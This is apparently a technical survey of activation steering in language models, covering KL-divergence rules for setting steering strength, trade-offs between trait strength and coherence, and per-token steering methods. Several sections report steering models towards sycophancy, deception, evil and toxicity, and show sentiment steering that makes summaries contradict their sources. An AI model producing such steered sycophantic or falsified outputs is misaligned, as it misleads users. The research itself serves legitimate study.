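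When α is small, δ is approximately αJv, where J is the Jacobian from the first section. Substituting gives the law:

KL(P‖Q) ≈ ½ α² vᵀJᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jv

Swapping P and Q changes only the terms in α³ and above, so it makes a negligible difference when α is small enough.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, which derives the law for the opposite order, notes that the right-hand side is half the variance of the logit shifts, with each token weighted by its unsteered probability. The variance is therefore tiny if steering shifts only the logits of tokens with negligible probability. In the dessert example, steering shifted the logits of "While", "I" and "That" by −1.03, −0.28 and 0, and their unsteered probabilities were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Half the variance is 0.077 nats, and the true KL divergence is 0.085 nats.

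The paper also has data showing that a vector's length poorly predicts its effect. It steered LFM2.5-1.2B, a small chat model, towards responses that a preference model rated highly, rather than towards a particular trait, using a separate vector for each position. With the quadratic penalty, the total length of the vectors was 340 and the KL divergence summed over a response was 47.5. With no penalty, the length was 475 and the KL divergence was 162. Under the square law, this 1.4-fold increase in length would only double the KL divergence, but it rose 3.4-fold, so the vectors without the penalty must also have pointed in more disruptive directions or been long enough for the law to fail.

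For a fixed vector, D grows as α², so the α needed to reach a target KL grows as the square root of that target. Raising the target from 0.01 to 0.05 nats per token multiplies α by √5, or about 2.2, and raising it from 0.01 to 0.10 multiplies α by √10, or about 3.2. If a vector reaches 0.01 at α = 1.5, the first guesses for the other two targets are 3.4 and 4.7.

The square root also roughly halves small relative errors in D. Suppose the mean KL divergence per prompt averages 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error of D is 0.003, or 6%, which gives an error of about 3% in α. Adding prompts reduces the error more than lengthening replies, because neighbouring positions in a reply tend to have similar KL divergences.

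The law is symmetric in α, so it predicts the same KL divergence for α and −α, but this symmetry soon fails in real models. If reversing the dessert vector exactly reversed the three logit shifts, the KL divergence would be 0.066 instead of 0.085, because the reversed vector raises the probability of "While", which was already the most likely token and has less room to rise. The search therefore needs a separate run for each sign.

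### Where the law breaks down

The rare-word example shows the law's most important failure for trait steering. When steering raised the logit of "Brilliant" by 5, the true KL(P‖Q) was 0.13 nats, but half the variance is only 0.012. The law underestimates the divergence because it weights the shift by the token's original probability of 0.001, even though steering raised that probability to 0.129. A vector for a trait the model seldom shows may therefore cause little divergence at small α, then rapidly more as α grows. Extrapolating from a small α with the square-root rule would then overshoot the target KL divergence.

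At large α, the quadratic law instead overestimates D(α), because D(α) plateaus. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that, for a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, the rise in loss on training text has the same form as the law above, half of α² times a variance across tokens. The training text then has the same distribution as the unsteered model's output, so the rise in loss equals D(α). The paper also reports the loss of real transformers on a million tokens of web text. The curves were U-shaped around α = 0 and flat at large positive and negative values, so the quadratic form holds only near α = 0.

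*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) used steering to swap facts, such as Kansas for Oklahoma, and measured KL(P‖Q) in the region in between, at multipliers of 5, 10 and 20. A straight line fitted most of the curves well (R² above 0.93 for 8 of 10 pairs of US states), though three points per line is a weak test. For Kansas and Oklahoma, the fitted line rises from 9.9 at a multiplier of 5 to 14.6 at 20. Quadrupling the multiplier therefore raised the KL divergence by about half, whereas the square law would have multiplied it by 16. These values are around 200 times higher than a target of 0.05, so they are weak evidence about gentle steering. They do show that using the square-root rule to scale down from one measurement at a high coefficient would be misleading.

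The square-root rule is best used to propose the next α to try, and the researcher still has to measure D at that value. In the earlier search, starting from D = 0.016 at α = 2, the rule gives α = 3.5 for a target of 0.05, which is closer to the answer of 3.4 than the first interpolated value was.

### A closed-form limit

*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* gives a formula for the largest α that keeps the KL divergence below a chosen ε, with the aim of avoiding the search. Its method, Activation-Steered Compression, shortens the reasoning that some models write before they answer. It steers verbosity, which is more a matter of style than a personality trait.

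The proof starts from the exact formula for KL(P‖Q). The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ can never stretch a vector by more than a factor of ½, and the second-order term brings in another ½, so

KL(P‖Q) ≤ ¼ ‖δ‖²

The next step is to limit the length of δ. Two constants are needed: a, the length of Jv, which measures how fast the logits move at first, and L, which limits how fast J itself changes along the way. For a vector of length one, the logit shift is then at most αa + ½Lα² long. Squaring this and dividing by 4 gives

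KL(P‖Q) ≤ ¼a²α² + ¼aLα³ + (1/16)L²α⁴

The paper drops the last term, sets the rest equal to ε and substitutes x = Lα/a, which leaves a cubic equation:

x³ + x² = 4εL²/a⁴

Its positive root gives a provisional coefficient of ax/L. To make up for the missing term, the paper multiplies this by 1 − x/4.

With a = 2, L = 0.5 and the paper's ε of 0.001, the right-hand side is 0.0000625 and x is about 0.0079. The provisional coefficient is 4x, or about 0.0315, and the correction lowers it to 0.0314. With L = 0 the limit would be 2√ε/a, or 0.0316, so the curvature hardly changes the coefficient in this example.

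The cubic isn't necessary. The three terms of the bound are the square of αa + ½Lα², divided by 4, so the condition is simply αa + ½Lα² ≤ 2√ε. That is a quadratic, with the solution

α = (√(a² + 4L√ε) − a) / L

This keeps all three terms, needs no correction factor and gives 0.0315 for the same numbers.

The bound is safe but can be extremely loose, because a counts every token in the vocabulary equally, however unlikely. Suppose the logit shifts across a 50,000-token vocabulary have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 per unit of α. Then a is 0.1 × √50,000, or 22.4, and the bound limits α to about 0.0028 for ε = 0.001. If the shifts have the same spread among the likely tokens, the small-α law gives an α of 0.45 for the same KL divergence, about 160 times as large.

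### From the proof to the experiments

The limit is guaranteed only if a and L hold wherever the vector acts, and the paper estimates both from 50 hidden states. It uses the median for a, so the true value is higher for about half of them. For L it uses the 95th percentile of a second-derivative measurement taken at the unsteered activation, but the proof needs L to hold along the whole path from 0 to α. These estimates are sensible, but they make the limit empirical rather than proven. The proof also assumes a vector of length one, while the paper's steering vector is a mean difference left at its natural length. Applying a limit computed for the unit vector to a vector of length 10 would make the steering ten times too strong.

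The method is close to the mean-difference methods described earlier. For each of 50 maths questions, the target model writes a verbose chain of reasoning and GPT-4o writes a concise one. The vector is the average difference between the activations at the last token of each text. The two texts differ in author as well as length, so the vector may also encode some of GPT-4o's writing style.

The table shows the coefficients the paper used, as listed in its appendix, beside the results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, and GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. "Tokens" is the average length of the reasoning, without and with steering.

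| Model | α | MATH500: tokens | MATH500: accuracy | GSM8K: tokens | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 0.275 | 3,984 → 1,543 | 88.8% → 89.0% | 1,080 → 536 | 88.6% → 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 0.46 | 3,554 → 2,353 | 89.2% → 89.2% | 2,610 → 850 | 89.1% → 89.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.50 | 4,508 → 2,222 | 93.8% → 94.2% | 1,530 → 830 | 96.5% → 96.4% |

The reasoning became 34% to 67% shorter, and accuracy barely changed. The paper's text attributes the 61% cut on MATH500 to the Llama model, but its results table lists it under Qwen. One question on MATH500 is worth 0.2 percentage points, so the small accuracy gains aren't meaningful, but a serious loss would have been visible. The effect also doesn't depend on calibrating on the same questions. With a vector from GSM8K, the Qwen model still used only 1,631 tokens on MATH500 and scored 88.8%.

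The compression works, but it is less clear whether the KL limit had much to do with it. With ε = 0.001, the bound requires the whole logit shift to have a length of at most 2√0.001, or 0.063, so the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities can change by only about 9% at each step. Such changes can add up, since 0.001 nats per token over 3,984 tokens comes to 4 nats, but a 61% cut in reasoning is still a lot to achieve with them. For α = 0.275 to satisfy the bound on Qwen, a would have to be 0.23 or less across the entire vocabulary. The paper doesn't report a, L, or a measured KL divergence at any of the coefficients in the table, though a single run measuring D(α) would have answered the question.

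The paper supports the formula with a test on the Qwen model and MATH500, in which accuracy began to drop near the formula's chosen coefficient as α was raised from 0 to 0.5. The test covers only one model and one dataset, and the agreement depends on the choice of ε. The chosen coefficient grows roughly with √ε, so an equally reasonable ε of 0.004 would have doubled it to about 0.55, beyond the tested range. A formula like this is probably most useful for choosing where to start a grid search over α.

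### Limits, penalties and the missing trait studies

A KL divergence can also serve as an upper limit. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* suggests finding the largest α before the output visibly degenerates, then choosing the α below it that makes the concept most frequent while keeping the rise in loss within a set limit. If a vector works best at a KL divergence of 0.02, a researcher with an upper limit of 0.05 can stop there, whereas a target of 0.05 would require a larger coefficient. An upper limit suits someone who wants the best usable model, but a common target is better for comparing vectors.

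*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* instead subtracts a multiple of its quadratic KL estimate from the reward while it optimises the vectors. The multiplier sets how heavily KL divergence counts against reward, but the final KL divergence is unknown until the optimisation ends. Chalnev and colleagues' rule of raising the loss by 0.5 is closer to a KL target, though the loss increase and the KL divergence agree only on text from the unsteered model.

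The search described here seems to be untried for plain trait vectors, such as those for sycophancy or the Big Five. The only published work that appears to choose each coefficient by searching for a common KL target is Kaneko and colleagues' experiments on sentiment and truthfulness. Other work would be easy to miss because the idea has no settled name and could be called "matched-KL", "iso-KL" or "KL budget". Studies of personality steering usually judge strength by trait scores. *The Steerable Self*, for example, compares several ways of steering the Big Five in small Llama chat models, and reports that adding a vector raised the average judge score by about 25% at the best layer. Computing D(α) for the same vectors would require only the calibration texts and a few passes through the model, with no new training or judge model.

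## How trait strength and coherence change with the coefficient

A KL target sets how far steering shifts the model's output distribution, but not whether the text shows the trait or stays coherent, so researchers score those separately. The trait score measures how strongly a response shows the trait, and the coherence score measures how fluent, relevant and free of repetition it is. Beyond a certain value of the coefficient α, strengthening the trait usually reduces coherence, and beyond a larger α both scores fall.

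### Measures of coherence

Most studies use a judge model to rate coherence, but the instructions they give it differ. Herbster and colleagues ask only about fluency, structure and grammar. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, ask about fluency and logical consistency, and collect a separate rating for relevance to the question.

Other measures need no judge. Perplexity here means how improbable the steered text is under an unsteered model, whereas Aparin and Gaintseva measured a steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of such sequences, so repetition lowers it. Accuracy on a benchmark such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, shows whether the steered model can still answer questions but doesn't test its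 writing.

The table shows some of these measures for invented replies to the dessert question. The ratings are guesses at what a sensible judge would give, and the Distinct-2 values are calculated from the definition.

| Reply | Language quality | Relevance | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You'd soon run short of protein and fibre. | High | High | 1.0 |
| The Danube flows through ten countries. | High | Low | 1.0 |
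| Dunno. Cake has eggs, so it's, like, breakfast? | Medium | High | 1.0 |
| Great idea! Great idea! Great idea! | Low | Medium | 0.4 |

A judge that scores only language would give the sentence about the Danube full marks. A judge that scores logical consistency would mark down the reply about cake, even though a carelessness vector should produce such a reply, so part of the apparent damage would be the trait itself. Perplexity could rank the last two replies in the wrong order, because each repetition of "Great idea!" is easier to predict than the one before, and a long enough loop can have lower perplexity than good prose.

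A single coherence score can miss problems that steering causes. Herbster and colleagues chose steering settings that kept at least 90% of the baseline's coherence on single replies. At those settings, adding a fixed vector still caused a lot of repetition in longer conversations, both within and across turns. It also lowered scores on capability benchmarks more than their two rules that adjust the steering for each token did.

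### Coherence and KL divergence

A reply can be incoherent at a low KL divergence and coherent at a high one. Suppose a vector makes the model open its reply to the dessert question with "Great idea!", and the probability that the reply starts with "While" falls from 0.7 to 0.01. If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, KL(P‖Q) at that position is 2.6 nats, but the reply can still be coherent.

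Suppose another vector changes nothing at 99% of positions, but at the remaining 1% it moves nine-tenths of the probability to a nonsense token that was previously almost impossible. KL(P‖Q) at those positions is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, so the average is only 0.023. That is well below a target of 0.05, yet a 200-token reply would contain about two nonsense tokens, and each could also make the text after it incoherent.

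### The usual curve

As α grows from zero, the trait score typically changes little at first, then rises, and finally falls as the text breaks down. Coherence stays close to its starting value and then drops, often before the trait score peaks. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) gives an example with seven types of question as targets rather than personality traits. The match to the target type rose with α, while the score for fluency and format fell at large α. For five of the seven types, the match at first improved with little loss of fluency.

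The coefficients at which these stages occur vary widely between set-ups. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found that Big Five vectors produced coherent text only for α between −0.4 and 0.4, and gibberish outside that range. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, trait scores were still rising at α = 2 for eight of the ten vectors. One likely reason for the difference is that the first study added a vector at every layer, so the effects accumulated. Feng and colleagues' tested range also probably ended before most trait scores peaked.

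A study that tests a narrow range of α can therefore miss the fall in the trait score, so that the score appears only to rise with α. A coarse grid can miss the useful range if one value does nothing and the next produces gibberish.

### Fifty behaviours in one model

Bas and Novak ran the broadest of these tests. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in five groups: personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as sycophancy and deception, persona archetypes such as pirates and vegan advocates, public figures, and styles such as double spacing. They extracted the vectors much as the persona-vector pipeline does and added them at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated the responses for trait expression, coherence and relevance.

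On average, trait scores rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell as the coefficient increased, approaching zero at the largest values. A minority of behaviours, mostly styles, benefited from stronger steering.

Bas and Novak also compared steering with a prompt that told the same model which persona to adopt. They give average trait scores for four of the groups:

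| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can strengthen dispositions the model already has, but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. The 38-point gap for public figures supports the claim about knowledge. The claim about dispositions is less secure, because the advantages of 2 or 3 points are small and steering damaged the text far more than prompting did. Averaged over all trials, steering scored 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and around 80 for prompting.

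The paper is also inconsistent about personality traits. In its description of the coefficient search, they peak lower and decline earlier than archetypes and styles, but they have the highest average in the table above. The averages may come from different coefficients, which Bas and Novak don't specify, so it's unclear how coherent the model was when it scored 90.8. The ranking of the groups is therefore weak evidence that personality is especially easy to steer.

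The scoring may also make strong steering look better than it is. Bas and Novak treated a rating as missing when the judge refused or gave too little probability to valid scores. If that happened more often with gibberish, the averages leave out some of the worst responses. A judge could also mistake gibberish for the trait. Hallucination, for example, was among the most steerable behaviours, gaining over 60 points relative to prompting, but a model will also make things up when it can no longer follow the question.

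Bas and Novak ran two further experiments on what determines a good coefficient. Across the 50 behaviours, the separation between the positive and negative examples didn't predict the average trait score (r = −0.045, p = 0.76). In the other experiment, vectors built from more examples worked best at higher coefficients. Bas and Novak take this to mean that cleaner vectors tolerate stronger steering. But they also found that the raw difference between the two groups shrank as they added examples. A shorter vector needs a larger α to steer by the same amount, so this could also explain the result. Repeating the test with vectors of equal length would distinguish the two explanations. The plotted result covers only the vegan persona.

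### What the theory of steering strength proves

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* uses proofs about a toy model to explain why stronger steering can first raise and then lower a word's probability. Every token belongs to exactly one concept, every context contains tokens from a single concept, and a token is more likely after a context of its own concept. The model has no attention or stack of layers. It stores one vector for each context, multiplies that vector by an output matrix, and reproduces the training probabilities exactly. The steering vector is the mean difference between the vectors for contexts with the target concept and those for contexts without it.

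Because the logits of this model are linear in the stored vector, adding αv adds αM(z) to the logit of each token z. M(z) is the token's average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. The steered probability is therefore

p(z, α) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

The slope of ln p(z, α) is M(z) minus the average of M under the steered distribution. That average rises with α because steering moves probability towards tokens with a larger M. A token therefore gains probability while its M is above the average and loses it once the average is higher. Only tokens with the largest M gain at every α, and only those with the smallest M lose at every α.

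Suppose a reply can open with "While", "Good" or "Brilliant", with M equal to −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Token | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| While | 0.900 | 0.739 | 0.426 | 0.133 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Good | 0.090 | 0.201 | 0.315 | 0.268 | 0.138 | 0.022 |
| Brilliant | 0.010 | 0.061 | 0.259 | 0.598 | 0.837 | 0.978 |

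The probability of "Good" peaks at α = 2.25, and then "Brilliant" replaces it. The combined probability of these two agreeable words rises from 10% to 26%, 57%, 87%, 97% and almost 100%, following the S-shaped curve that the theory predicts for a whole concept. But by α = 6 the model has only one way to open its reply, so a concept can keep becoming more likely while the model loses its ability to write.

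The theory also proves that the probabilities of tokens outside the target concept peak at a smaller α than those of tokens within it. There may therefore be a useful range of α in which the concept is likely but probability has not yet concentrated on a few words. The peaks' positions depend on the context, so the best α may differ between prompts.

Under the same assumptions, training loss almost inevitably rises quadratically at small α, because a model that has learned its training data perfectly has the lowest possible loss on that data. Steering can lower the loss on other text, as it did for the agreeable writer in the dessert example.

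### How well real models fit the theory

The experiments cover 11 models with up to 8 billion parameters and 12 concepts. Nine are traits or moods, including sycophancy, evil and joy, and the other three are mathematics, coding and medicine. As the theory predicts, the probabilities of most plotted tokens rose and then fell as α increased, while a few rose throughout. The plots show only tokens that were among the eight most likely at a very high α, usually 200, so they don't represent the vocabulary as a whole. At the final layer, where a real model most resembles the toy one, the tokens that came to dominate were generally those with the most extreme M, but this did not generally hold at middle layers.

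At α = 200, the most likely tokens for sycophancy included "brilliant", "admiring" and "impeccable". These are words of praise, but they don't show that the model would agree with a false claim.

To test the S-shaped curve, the researchers generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every α, and a judge decided whether each completion contained the concept. The curves were mostly S-shaped, with more exceptions when they steered early layers. However, they told the judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense. Bas and Novak's judge instead rated how far the response showed the trait. A page that only repeats the word "brilliant" would pass the first test, but it is a poor example of a sycophantic answer. This difference may explain why the first study found a curve that levels off at the top, while Bas and Novak found one that falls.

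The judge also caused an early spike in one model's evil curve by counting words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Instructions with clearer examples removed most of the spike. Even the new instructions required the judge to accept repetitive wording, so the curve still measured vocabulary more than behaviour. Accuracy on MMLU, which doesn't depend on such a judge, fell as steering towards evil grew stronger.

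### Steering summaries

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) studied the trade-off on the practical task of summarising chats, news articles and scientific papers. It, steered 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, at strengths from −5 to 5. The targets were topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability rather than personality traits. But a summary can be checked against its source, so the study could detect false statements that a fluency rating would miss.

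GPT-5-mini rated 250 summaries, apparently steered for readability, on simplicity, fluency and faithfulness to the source, each from 0 to 1. The table shows these ratings.

| Strength | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
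| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Simplicity was 0.94 at strengths of both 0.5 and 1.5, but fluency fell from 0.99 to 0.69. In the negative direction, which should make the text more complex, simplicity keeps falling all the way to −5 with no turning point, presumably because ruined text is hard to read and so gets the same low simplicity score as sophisticated prose. Whether a trait curve turns down can therefore depend on whether gibberish scores high or low on that trait.

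The other targets responded differently. Sentiment shifted steadily with strength in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Topic scores rose up to a strength of 2 and fell at 5. Toxicity barely appeared below a strength of 2, which Braun and colleagues attribute to safety training, and at that strength the summaries were often loops of toxic words. Larger models lost less fluency and faithfulness at high strengths.

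Factual errors tended to appear before the repetition did. In one example, the source article reported that people had criticised the airline Finnair on social media over its claims about flights in Ukrainian airspace. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model, steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". The sentence is fluent and on topic, so a coherence judge without access to the article would have no basis for marking it down.

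Braun and colleagues counted contradictions of the source in 25 news summaries per setting. With sentiment steering, the small Llama model produced 10 contradictions at −1.5 and 9 at 1.5, compared with 4 without steering. The 8-billion-parameter model produced 3, 4 and 1 at the same settings. They report that sentiment steering causes significantly more errors than readability steering, which is plausible because a cheerful summary of bad news has to change the content. But the counts are too small to establish this. At −1.5, the small model made 10 errors with sentiment steering and 7 with readability steering.

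Prompting had little effect on quality, but it changed the small Llama model's sentiment less than strong steering did. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentiment was −0.08 with a neutral prompt, 0.27 with a prompt for optimism, 0.20 with steering at strength 1, and 0.79 with steering at strength 2. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective.

Combining prompting and steering gave the strongest control. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, a steering strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt moved sentiment to about 0.5, while steering without the prompt needed a strength of about 1.5 to reach the same level. The combination damaged text more than steering alone at the same strength, but because it needed less strength for the same effect, Braun and colleagues judged it the best trade-off overall. It makes sense for someone who only wants a cheerful summary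 to try the prompt first and add a weak vector if the prompt isn't enough.

### Choosing a point on the curve

Herbster and colleagues choose the α with the highest trait score among those that keep at least 90% of the coherence of the unsteered model under a well-behaved system prompt. Without this floor, the highest trait score could fall at an α where the text is already becoming incoherent.

A second rule picks the α that maximises a combination of the trait score, T, and coherence, C. The combination can be the product, TC, or the harmonic mean, 2TC/(T + C), both of which are zero if either score is zero. An ordinary average is unsuitable because it would rate gibberish with a perfect trait score the same as a perfectly coherent reply that shows none of the trait.

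The third rule, the KL target, uses neither score. In this invented example for a sycophancy vector, D is the mean KL divergence in nats per token.

| α | Trait | Coherence | D | Product | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 95 | 0 | 950 | 18.1 |
| 1 | 18 | 94 | 0.012 | 1,692 | 30.2 |
| 2 | 35 | 92 | 0.05 | 3,220 | 50.7 |
| 3 | 55 | 87 | 0.12 | 4,785 | 67.4 |
| 4 | 78 | 75 | 0.23 | 5,850 | 76.5 |
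| 5 | 82 | 50 | 0.40 | 4,100 | 62.1 |
| 6 | 45 | 20 | 0.60 | 900 | 27.7 |

A KL target of 0.05 selects α = 2. A coherence floor of 85.5, which is 90% of the unsteered score, selects α = 3. The product and the harmonic mean both select α = 4, and the highest trait score is at α = 5. The same vector's trait score is therefore 35, 55, 78 or 82, depending on the rule.

The floor suits a deployed model because it sets an explicit limit on acceptable damage. But the 90% threshold is arbitrary, and noise in the ratings can determine whether a setting near it passes. With 40 responses and a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of a coherence score is 2.4 points. The score of 87 at α = 3 is only 1.5 points above the floor, so that setting could easily fail with a fresh set of responses.

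The combined scores have no threshold, but they can rise even when coherence falls, as long as the trait score rises enough. Here they are higher at α = 4 than at α = 3 because sycophancy rises by 23 points while coherence falls by 12, though a user might not think the gain justifies the loss. The product and the harmonic mean can also rank results differently. A trait score of 90 with a coherence of 60 has a higher product than a score of 73 on both (5,400 against 5,329), but a lower harmonic mean (72 against 73). Changing the trait scale from 0–100 to 0–10 wouldn't change which α has the highest product, but it could change which has the highest harmonic mean.

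Of these rules, only the KL target needs no judge, so text that fools a judge can't affect the α this rule selects. It isn't always the most cautious rule, since a target of 0.23 would have selected α = 4. It also doesn't show whether the vector affects the trait or whether the text at the chosen α is coherent. Adding a coherence floor would catch incoherent text.

Whatever rule is used to choose α, the final scores should come from prompts that were not used to choose it, because the best of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. Kaneko and colleagues kept their calibration and test texts separate, and ran their sentiment classifier only on the 50 tokens that the model added to each test sentence.

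The choice of rule can also affect which method looks best. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found in *Steer Like the LLM* that their method, which varies the steering strength from token to token, beat existing methods most clearly when the comparison controlled for high coherence. Comparing only peak trait scores could have hidden much of that advantage.

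## Steering only some tokens, inputs or components

A fixed coefficient adds the same αv at every token, but this push changes some predictions far more than others. Suppose only two words are possible at each point in a reply to the dessert question, and a sycophancy vector raises the logit of the more agreeable word by 1.5 for each unit of α. The KL divergence then depends on how likely that word already was:

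| Position | Unsteered probability of the agreeable word | KL(P‖Q) at α = 1 | KL(P‖Q) at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening word | 0.1 | 0.149 | 0.768 |
| After an opening of "Great" | 0.9 | 0.069 | 0.200 |
| Inside a fixed phrase | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.016 |

At α = 1 the KL divergence averages 0.073 nats, so a search targeting that mean would accept this coefficient. But the KL divergence is about 75 times as large at the opening word as inside the fixed phrase. The steering may be too strong at the opening word, or that may be exactly where a sycophancy vector should act. Methods that vary the strength from token to token differ on this point.

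### Setting the strength from the KL divergence

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, choose a new coefficient for every token:

1. Run the model on the text so far without steering.
2. Run it again on the same text with α = 2.
3. From each of the two distributions, take the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a limit such as 0.5, and pool them.
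4. Rescale both distributions to cover only this pool, and compute the KL divergence with the unsteered one first.
5. Use the result as the coefficient, or 2 if the result is larger, and generate the token.

The KL divergence therefore sets the steering strength. The more a strong push would change the prediction, the more strongly the method steers, up to α = 2. This limit doesn't cap the KL divergence itself. If the test run gives a KL divergence of 6 nats, the token gets α = 2, which is the setting that produced the 6 nats.

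The reasoning is that when the KL divergence is small, the text so far has already committed the model to the desired property, so further steering would only risk damage. In the example above, the opening word gets α = 0.77. At each of the other two positions, one word has more than half the probability both with and without steering. The pool therefore contains only that word, so the KL divergence is zero and no steering is applied. Without the pooling step, the coefficients there would be 0.20 and 0.02.

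Using a KL divergence as a coefficient is arbitrary, because nothing determines how large a coefficient a given divergence should produce. Switching to base-2 logarithms would raise the opening word's coefficient from 0.77 to 1.11. The rule also exaggerates differences in vector length. For weak steering, doubling the length of v quadruples the KL divergence in the test run, which quadruples α and makes αv eight times as long. Choosing α to reach a fixed KL divergence would instead halve α and leave αv unchanged.

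Scalena and colleagues tested the KL rule on Mistral 7B's chat model with language, safety and formality, none of which is a personality trait. When they steered towards Italian, the timing mattered. With steering at the first token only, the model began its answer about deserts with "Due", Italian for "two", but continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". A fixed α of 4 kept the answer in Italian but made it nonsense. Under the KL rule, the coefficient usually fell sharply after the first few tokens.

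Sycophancy may need steering for longer than Italian does. After five words of Italian, a model will probably continue in Italian without further steering, but a model that has praised the dessert diet can still begin the next sentence with "However". The rule could handle this, since steering would again have a large effect at that word, but nobody appears to have tested it.

When Scalena and colleagues combined a language with unsafe or informal answers, their rule usually gave the best balance between accuracy and perplexity. They ran each rival method at its own best α, so they did not compare the methods at equal trait strength or equal KL divergence. The rule also has its own settings, the test strength of 2 and the probability limit in step 3, although they present it as a way to avoid tuning α. They used a limit of 0.4 for the combined experiments and found that 0.5 worked best across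 all tasks.

The main drawback is the extra computation. Ordinary steering needs one forward pass per token, whereas this rule needs three: an unsteered pass, a test pass at α = 2 and a final pass at the chosen strength. Each additional property needs its own test pass, so steering towards unsafe Italian takes four. The unsteered and test passes can run in parallel, but the final pass can start only after they finish.

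### Capping the KL divergence

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, describe their rule as a simplified version of the one by Scalena and colleagues, but it does the opposite. They define a set A of candidate coefficients and choose

α* = max{α in A : KL(P‖Q(α)) ≤ ε}

where Q(α) is the next-token distribution at strength α and ε is the limit. Here a larger KL divergence leads to weaker steering. The table applies both rules to the three positions above, with candidates of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 and a limit of 0.1 nats.

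| Position | α when KL sets the strength | α when KL is capped |
|---|---|---|
| Opening word | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| After an opening of "Great" | 0 | 1 |
| Inside a fixed phrase | 0 | 2 |

The cap allows the strongest steering inside the fixed phrase, where steering has the least effect, and the weakest at the opening word, which sets the reply's attitude. This is safe, but it's an odd way to strengthen a trait. The cap is still useful because it offsets a longer vector with a smaller α, provided the candidates include one, and keeping the KL divergence within ε at every token also keeps the average within ε.

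Taking the largest acceptable candidate can go wrong if the KL divergence dips as α grows. In the earlier example, with candidates 2, 4, 8 and 16 and a limit of 0.05, the formula would pick 8 even though the KL divergence is already above the limit at 4. Stopping at the first candidate whose KL divergence exceeds the limit would avoid this.

With four candidates, the formula requires one unsteered pass and four steered ones. The chosen candidate's pass can also supply the next token, so the total is five passes, four more than ordinary steering. Zhao and colleagues seem to choose α once, before the reply begins, because they report about 130 milliseconds for testing the candidates and no measurable delay during generation. Repeating the test at every token would slow generation considerably. If they do choose α only once, the cap is guaranteed only for the prediction they tested, and later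 predictions in the reply could exceed it by any amount.

The experiments test agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, in simulated households, shops, science laboratories and grid worlds. On Qwen3-8B, the method raised the average score over four benchmarks from 30.6 to 36.3, while contrastive activation addition lowered it to 22.8. The method also builds a new vector for each task from the eight most similar past tasks, so we can't tell from these scores how much the KL cap contributed. The comparison didn't match the methods on KL divergence or steering strength, and it provides little evidence about traits such as sycophancy.

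### Keeping activations within their usual range

Setting the steering strength from the activations instead of the output distribution takes less compute. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) first collects activations from prompts on which the model naturally shows the desired behaviour. It then steers each token as far as possible without leaving the region where those activations normally lie.

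They measure position by Mahalanobis distance, which is distance from the average in units of the data's spread, so a step of a given size counts for more along a direction in which activations vary less. They first use PCA to reduce the activations to the few directions that explain about 40% of their variance, because distances are unreliable in thousands of dimensions. The boundary is the distance within which 95% of the collected activations fall.

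The squared distance is a quadratic function of α, so a formula gives the largest allowed coefficient directly. Suppose activations with the behaviour average (4, 0), with standard deviations of 1 and 2 along the two directions and no correlation. The boundary is at a distance of 2, and the steering vector is (2, 0). The formula then gives:

| Activation before steering | α | Activation after steering |
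|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.5 | (6, 0) |
| (5, 0) | 0.5 | (6, 0) |
| (7, 0) | −0.5 | (6, 0) |
| (1, 6) | 1.5 | (4, 6) |

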